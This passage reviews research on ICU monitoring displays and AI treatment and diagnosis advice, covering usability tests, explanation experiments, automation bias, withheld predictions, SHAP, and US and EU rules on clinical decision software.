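Most of these studies collected only opinions. *A Remote Patient-Monitoring System for Intensive Care Medicine* (Poncette, Mosch and colleagues, 2022), from the Charité hospital in Berlin, also measured whether a redesign made a screen easier to use. The study tested software that shows ICU patients' vital signs on a tablet elsewhere in the hospital, with one tile per patient. The software doesn't predict risk.

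Five staff members thought aloud while doing four tasks: adding a patient, finding a two-hour oxygen trend, correcting a bed number and removing a patient. They ran into 37 different problems. Of the 88 times a problem came up, 53 involved unclear labels, such as "IPI" for integrated pulmonary index. The researchers gave each problem one to four points for severity and one to four for frequency, and used the total to decide what to fix first. A problem that caused long delays (three points) for 80% of users (three points) scored six.

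They then built a new version and tested it with five other people. To measure efficiency, they counted the steps each person added, skipped or replaced compared with the ideal route through a task.

| Measure | Original | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| System Usability Scale, out of 100 | 68.5 | 89 |
| Average deviation from the ideal route | 8.8 steps | 3.2 steps |
| Failed tasks | 7 of 18 | 0 of 20 |

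All three differences were statistically significant. Failures fell from seven to none, mostly because of ordinary changes such as replacing obscure labels and asking users to confirm a new bed number. Confirming the bed number matters for safety because a nurse who opens the wrong bed may call about the wrong patient.

The comparison gave the redesign an advantage. The original was a working product connected to real patients, while the redesign was a clickable prototype with no live data and so avoided some of the delays of a real system. The researchers also used the same four tasks to find the problems and to test the solutions. None of the tasks required a clinical judgement, so the results don't show whether staff would recognise a deteriorating patient sooner.

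### Small samples and preferences

Five testers are enough to find common faults. If a fault affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n testers runs into it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects half of users, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five testers will encounter it, but the chance is only 41% if the fault affects a tenth of users. A team can notice a fault that only one tester encounters, but needs a much larger sample to estimate how many nurses prefer a format. A design team can therefore reasonably fix a confusing label after five tests, but shouldn't conclude from five opinions that most nurses want percentages.

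Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues. Several of the Florida participants were interested in AI research or already involved in it, and the hospital had invested heavily in the field. This is less of a problem for the cardiothoracic unit, where 14 of the 15 people invited agreed to take part, but they all worked in one ICU. Butler and colleagues had too few participants to compare nurses with physicians, so an apparent difference between roles may come from one or two outspoken people.

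Even a large survey of preferences wouldn't show which screen leads to better care. One clinician in the deterioration study suspected that most colleagues' opinions were "not based in data or good reason" and wanted designers to rely on studies of how displays perform. Familiarity probably explains some preferences. Participants in that study disliked comet-shaped graphs showing the age and spread of measurements, and one said this was because they weren't used to them. A few weeks of practice might have changed their minds. Experiments that measure clinicians' decisions can show whether a display works poorly or is just unfamiliar.

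### Asking before the model is fixed

The timing of these sessions limits what users can change. If the model, the alert threshold and who receives the alert are already settled, nurses can choose the colours but can't question whether the alert should exist. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users in the Design of Medication-Related Alerts* describes a hospital that surveyed staff after its prescribing alerts were already in use and got few replies. The researchers thought that staff had probably become disengaged and dissatisfied, and recommended consulting users early and regularly.

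Early sessions can influence the model itself. The nurses in Jeffery's interviews wanted detailed predictions, such as a new probability for each hour. In tests on old records, models that only classified patients had better F1 scores (0.27 to 0.33) than models that also estimated when an arrest would happen (0.19 to 0.26). F1 combines sensitivity and PPV in a number from 0 to 1. The nurses' request is a reason to consider the models that estimate timing, despite their lower scores, because timing affects whether a nurse should call now or check again later.

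Users can also identify faults that an accuracy test would miss. The cardiothoracic unit already had a sepsis score in its health record, but staff rarely used it. They said it performed poorly in their patients, in whom sepsis can look like cardiogenic shock, which occurs when the heart can't pump enough blood. One practitioner recalled sepsis warnings at other workplaces arriving about four hours after vital signs changed. The interviews took place in November 2023, so newer models may perform better, but their warnings would still be late if the data reached them slowly.

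Staff in the unit said some of the delay arose because nurses had to enter readings from some devices by hand every hour and fell behind on busy shifts. This can distort an accuracy test on old records. If a nurse measures a blood pressure at eight o'clock but enters it at eleven, the record may list it under eight. A researcher who replays the record then gives the model the reading three hours before the live system would have had it, so a warning that would have reached the nurse late looks early in the test.

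## Experiments on displays and explanations

Researchers can test whether a display improves decisions by giving clinicians cases with known outcomes and counting the correct answers. *ClinicalVis* (Ghassemi, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) used this method with a scenario close to tele-ICU work. The display had no risk score, so the experiment measured only the effect of a clearer data layout.

### Two minutes per patient

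Ghassemi and colleagues asked 14 clinicians to imagine starting a shift in a remote centre covering two hospitals with different record systems. One hospital's records appeared in an imitation of a commercial health record, with the values in tables. The other's appeared in ClinicalVis, which puts the past 24 hours on one page. It shows vital signs as line charts, each laboratory test as a small trend line and notes as marks on a shared timeline.

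Each clinician reviewed eight real, anonymised records on each interface. They had two minutes per record but could ask for more. They then decided whether bedside staff should prepare for a ventilator, a vasopressor, both or neither in the next 12 hours, and rated their confidence from −2 to 2.

| | Imitation health record | ClinicalVis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for patients who needed a vasopressor | 50% | 69% |
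| Correct for patients who needed a ventilator | 56% | 63% |
| Correct for patients who needed neither | 72% | 68% |
| Correct vasopressor decisions, all patients | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| Correct ventilator decisions, all patients | 55.4% | 58.9% |
| Average confidence | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Average time per patient | 87 seconds | 86 seconds |

Overall accuracy was poor on both screens. Half the patients needed neither treatment, so a clinician who always answered "no" would have been right at least half the time on each question. With ClinicalVis, participants recognised more of the patients who needed treatment but did slightly worse with those who didn't. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from participants being more willing to prepare equipment when in doubt, and in a tele-ICU that caution means more calls.

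The experiment was too small to rule out a worthwhile gain. Clinicians completed 112 patient reviews with each interface, so the margin of error on a difference in accuracy is about 13 percentage points, even if every review counts as independent. Six of the 14 clinicians also spent less than four hours a week in an ICU, and regular tele-ICU staff might benefit more from the charts.

Participants clearly preferred ClinicalVis. They reported less effort and discouragement with it, and nine said they had done badly on the last few records in the other interface because they were tired. Average times were nearly the same, but participants using ClinicalVis spent more of their time checking decisions and less looking for information. A tele-ICU nurse reviews far more than 16 records in a shift, so reducing fatigue could matter more during a shift than it did in the 50-minute session.

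The rise in confidence was statistically significant, but the rise in accuracy was not. Confidence may lead a remote nurse to call sooner, which helps if the nurse is right, but it also makes the nurse's mistakes harder for the bedside team to correct. Seven participants said that not seeing the patient made them considerably less confident, and the results suggest their caution was justified.

### Avatars, polygons and other new monitors

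In *Avatar-based patient monitoring improves information transfer, diagnostic confidence and reduces perceived workload*, Bergauer, Braun and colleagues (2023) tested a display that turns monitor data into an animated figure of the patient. The figure's skin turns purple when blood oxygen is low, heat waves surround the body during a fever, and tubes and lines appear where they enter the body.

Twenty-five nurses and 25 physicians from five hospitals in Switzerland, Germany and Spain saw each of five scenarios twice, once as an avatar and once on a conventional monitor, for 15 seconds each time. They then had to remember whether each vital sign was low, safe, high or not measured, and which tubes and lines the patient had. They got 14.1 of 22 items right with the avatar and 11.3 with the monitor. With the avatar, they also felt more confident and rated their workload 7.6 points lower on a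 100-point scale.

Most of the gain came from the tubes and lines. For vital signs alone, the rate of correct answers was only 10% higher with the avatar (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%). The test also favored the avatar because participants had to answer in the categories it displays, such as "too high", whereas a nurse on the phone needs the actual blood pressure. The experiment shows that people can take in more at a glance with the avatar, which could help a nurse scanning many rooms, but participants didn't have to choose a patient or a treatment.

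*Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* (Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 16 studies of new monitor displays. Twelve found faster detection or response, and ten found better accuracy or more efficient treatment. These improvements usually appeared in only some of the test scenarios. Only three studies of graphical displays found a benefit in every scenario, and none of them compared the new display with a conventional monitor that showed both numbers and waveforms.

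One experiment tested a hexagon whose corners moved as six vital signs changed. Thirteen trainee anaesthetists noticed changes faster and more accurately with it than with plain numbers, but the manufacturer removed the hexagon from its next machine because few customers used it. The hexagon also had a flaw that the experiment did not reveal. To make a healthy patient look like a regular hexagon, the designers had to scale all six measurements to the same length, so a dangerous change in one could look smaller than a harmless change in another.

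Another display combined 35 measurements and was placed beside the usual monitors. Three anaesthetists using it missed a simulated blood loss that everyone without it recognised. Half of the 16 participants stopped using the usual monitors when they had the new display. After interviews and eye tracking, the designers removed the items people ignored and rearranged the rest, and all eight anaesthetists in a second test recognised the blood loss. A tele-ICU that adds a score on a separate screen similarly risks drawing attention away from the vital signs.

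### Advice that clinicians negotiate with

A risk score adds a judgement to the data, and designers often show the reasons for it, as Emory did on the back of its patient cards. Many believe that reasons make a score safer by letting clinicians spot a bad one. Several experiments have tested this belief, mostly by giving physicians advice about treatment or diagnosis.

Sivaraman and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 ICU clinicians respond to software that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis. Fifteen were attending physicians, and the rest were advanced practice providers or physicians in training. Each treated four patients from old records while thinking aloud. They saw no advice for the first patient and only a recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five features that contributed most to the software's assessment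 of the patient. For the last, they saw five treatments ranked by the software and how often clinicians had chosen each one.

Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the feature chart than when it was a plain recommendation, but the chart had no visible effect on their decisions. They chose the same treatment as the software about 42% of the time with every version, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen its advice.

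The recordings show differences between clinicians that an average like this hides. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and two largely trusted it. Three considered it and then accepted or rejected all of it. The other 12 negotiated, for example by giving the recommended fluid but holding back the vasopressor. Remote nurses might do something similar with a sepsis score, accepting that a patient needs attention but disagreeing about how soon. A screen that offers only "agree" and "dismiss" can't record partial agreement.

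Everyone saw the four versions in the same order, so growing familiarity could explain some of the differences in ratings. The researchers chose cases in which the software disagreed with most clinicians. Nobody knows the best treatment for these patients, so the experiment shows whether explanations increased agreement but not whether they improved care.

A larger experiment had a similar result. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 ICU doctors to choose doses for 16 patients each. For each patient, the doctor saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the most important features. The AI recommendations changed fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour without the list and 85 with it. The average change in vasopressor dose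 was the same either way.

Doctors who called the explanations useful were no more likely to follow the advice that came with them. Some said the listed features made no physiological sense. Such features may reflect a real pattern that clinicians don't know about or an accident of the data, and clinicians can't tell which from the list.

### When the advice is wrong

An explanation is most valuable if it helps people reject bad advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. Clinicians decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants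 in 13 US states.

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with an ordinary model and its explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and explanations did not prevent the harm. These explanations were images. A list of factors might have exposed the bias more clearly, for instance by naming a feature unrelated to the diagnosis, but the researchers didn't test one.

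Clinicians do better when the AI's error is obvious. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 ICU physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis, first without advice and then after seeing a recommendation with four kinds of explanation. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous, such as a large vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

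The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% in the paper's abstract also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion. When the nurse followed a script to argue against a physician's decision, the physician changed the dose only 5% of the time. These results are fairly reassuring, but the unsafe doses were extreme and nobody was under time pressure. Even under these conditions, about one in six unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead unless a senior colleague had intervened.

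The explanations don't appear to be why the other physicians avoided following unsafe advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report where 19 of the physicians looked. Their eyes stopped on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation received 94 looks in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but this difference could be due to chance, and the sample was too small to tell. Festor and colleagues add that the physicians didn't look back at the chart or the vital signs more often after unsafe advice. They probably recognised a bad dose from what they already knew about the patient, knowledge that a tele-ICU nurse opening an unfamiliar chart doesn't have.

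*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) studied decisions in medical emergencies and gave each of its 35 participants 12 recommendations, three of which were wrong. The researchers placed the wrong ones in borderline cases, where a real system would be most likely to make mistakes. A sepsis score will also make many of its errors on borderline patients, where they are harder to notice, so experiments with obvious errors probably overestimate how well staff would catch the score's mistakes.

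### Nurses watching remote patients

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports the experiment closest to tele-ICU work. In a remote monitoring scenario, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how likely each patient was to need urgent care. The experiment tested three aids for recognising patients about to have an emergency, including combinations of AI predictions and explanations.

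Accurate predictions improved nurses' performance by 50% to 60%, according to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*. Inaccurate predictions made it much worse. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this, because such a test counts wrong predictions without measuring how many nurses they mislead. The researchers therefore want hospitals to test software and staff together, arguing in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* that "it's the joint human-machine capabilities that matter."

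Nearly all the participants were students, who might rely on a prediction more than experienced tele-ICU nurses would. Experience seems to reduce the harm from wrong predictions but not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

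*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a small study, found the opposite pattern. Ten clinicians judged whether patients needed hospital admission and agreed with the software 86% of the time on average. Those with more years of experience agreed more often, but with so few people, that could easily be chance. The cases the software got wrong also seemed harder than the others, so clinicians might have made some of the same mistakes on their own.

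### Hiding a doubtful prediction

If wrong predictions mislead people, a designer might hide the ones most likely to be wrong. COMPOSER at UC San Diego does something similar when it withholds a score for a patient whose data look unfamiliar. Researchers usually estimate the benefit of hiding predictions by assuming that clinicians who see no prediction will decide as they would without the software.

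Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each treated nine patients with acute respiratory failure, the first three without AI. For the other six, one group saw every prediction. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The researchers hid the correct ones to make the system imperfect.

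| For the conditions with doubtful predictions | Correct treatment decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 62% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% |

Withholding predictions recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. It also changed the kind of mistake clinicians made, as they more often failed to treat a condition the patient had. Before starting, they had acknowledged that a withheld prediction didn't mean the patient was healthy. Perhaps some still took the missing prediction as a weak sign that nothing was wrong, especially when the software gave scores for the patient's other possible conditions. The increase in untreated conditions was greatest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice.

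Training alone may therefore not stop tele-ICU staff from reading a missing score as "low risk". Designers should test any label that explains why a score is missing before relying on it. The system in the experiment used the known diagnoses to find every wrong prediction, so a real system would perform worse.

### What a list of factors explains

The feature chart that Sivaraman and colleagues tested used SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among its inputs. SHAP calculates how much each input adds to the prediction, averaged over every order in which the model could receive the inputs. Suppose a model gives a typical patient a 2% risk of sepsis. A fast heart rate alone raises the risk to 6%, a fever alone raises it to 5%, and the two together raise it to 15%.

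| Order | Points added by heart rate | Points added by fever |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate first | 4 | 9 |
| Fever first | 10 | 3 |
| Average | 7 | 6 |

The averages add up to 13 percentage points, the difference between 2% and 15%. But the calculation describes only the model, so it would be the same whether the patient had sepsis or influenza. The fever would still get its six points if it were a typing error, so the list can accurately explain a wrong prediction.

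A list of the inputs behind a score can also suggest false causes. Some models, including Duke's, use clinicians' own actions as inputs, so "antibiotic ordered" could appear at the top of the list. The antibiotic didn't cause the infection, and cancelling it would lower the score while putting the patient in more danger. The problem is less obvious when an input stands in for something else. High blood urea nitrogen may raise a score because it often accompanies dehydration or kidney failure, but lowering it without treating the underlying condition would not help the patient.

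Sometimes the list explains a different step from the one the clinician cares about. The software in the 2023 experiment first placed each patient in one of 750 groups, then recommended the treatment with the best estimated results for that group. The chart explained only the choice of group, not why the treatment was a good one. One physician expected the advice to depend on central venous pressure and was puzzled to see a kidney test instead. The extra information made the physician "try and guess where the recommendations are coming from."

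It is still reasonable to show the factors behind a risk score. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* reports interviews with nurses and doctors, seven of whom thought explanations could relieve mental overload or prompt safety checks. Visible inputs can also expose a mistyped reading or give a remote nurse a fact to open a call with.

In the same interviews, one senior doctor said, "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink." This is sensible when the model is right, but the danger is that a plausible explanation of a wrong score would prompt the same rethink.

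To check an entry or prepare a call, staff need only the recent values with their direction and time, not a calculation of each factor's weight. A designer could show these for the main inputs under a heading such as "data that raised the score", which is less likely to mislead than "causes". The experiments on explanations measured diagnoses, doses and judgements of urgency, so they don't show whether such a list would help nurses find data errors or make clearer calls. Researchers could test this by planting mistyped results in some cases and giving half the nurses the score alone and the other half the score with its inputs.

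### What US rules require

Regulators also want clinicians to see the basis for advice. Under a 2016 US law, decision support software avoids regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals. CoMET would fail this condition regardless of its display, because it analyses the heart's electrical trace.

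Under the FDA's 2026 guidance, listing the factors on a card would not be enough to exempt a sepsis alarm, because the decision is too urgent for clinicians to review them. The experiments support the FDA's caution, since even clinicians with time to study an explanation often failed to use it to catch errors. They also suggest that "able to review" is a weak standard, because a screen can meet it whether or not people use the information it shows.

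From January 2025, separate US rules required developers of certified health record software to give users information about the predictive models they supply, including each model's intended use, the data used to build it and how well it performed in tests. This information describes the model as a whole, much like Duke's "Model Facts" sheet, and doesn't explain an individual patient's score. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these requirements. A hospital that requires the same information in its purchase contract will have it even if the requirements are removed.

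### European duties and the AMPEL platform

In the European Union, software that warns of deterioration can count as a medical device even if it never recommends a treatment. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* describes one such system at a 1,050-bed Romanian hospital. The software scores adult inpatients and sends ranked alerts to the ward nursing station. It carries a CE mark as a class IIa device, a moderate-risk category that requires an outside body to assess the product.

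The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Users must receive enough information to interpret the output, and the people who oversee a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias. The Romanian software will probably count as high-risk, and the hospital already treats it that way under its own procedures. The hospital's duties under the Act did not yet apply when researchers surveyed its nurses, around March 2026. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for medical devices of this kind, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay of up to a year.

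Twrdik, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *The AMPEL Platform*, show how such duties can affect a screen's design. AMPEL is open-source software from the University of Leipzig Medical Center that helps hospitals build their own decision support under EU medical device law. It includes the documents hospitals need for quality and risk management, but each hospital still has to write the part that connects AMPEL to its own records.

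AMPEL's main screen lists the latest result from each algorithm for one patient, with severe findings in red and moderate ones in yellow. Normal results, classed as green, appear without colour to avoid distraction. Selecting a result opens a page with its calculation, earlier results and a recommended action. The algorithms run whenever new data arrive, so, unlike at UC San Diego, a warning doesn't depend on somebody opening the chart.

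The first hospital system built on AMPEL looks for kidney injury and checks whether the patient is taking vancomycin, an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys. It emails alerts to a team of pharmacists. In one example, the screen shows a rise in creatinine associated with vancomycin and recommends further tests and treatment. This explanation is easier to trust than a list of factors from a neural network, because the algorithm applies a fixed rule and the screen can show exactly why the alert was triggered. The wording "associated with" is appropriate because the patient's kidneys may be failing for another reason.

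Over six months, the system sent 3,755 alerts, or about 20 a day. A pharmacist can inspect every line of its code and still not know how often an alert leads to a better prescription. Twrdik and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that open code and documents let medical staff place "utmost confidence" in the advice. The team plans to publish a separate study of how many alerts were clinically relevant.
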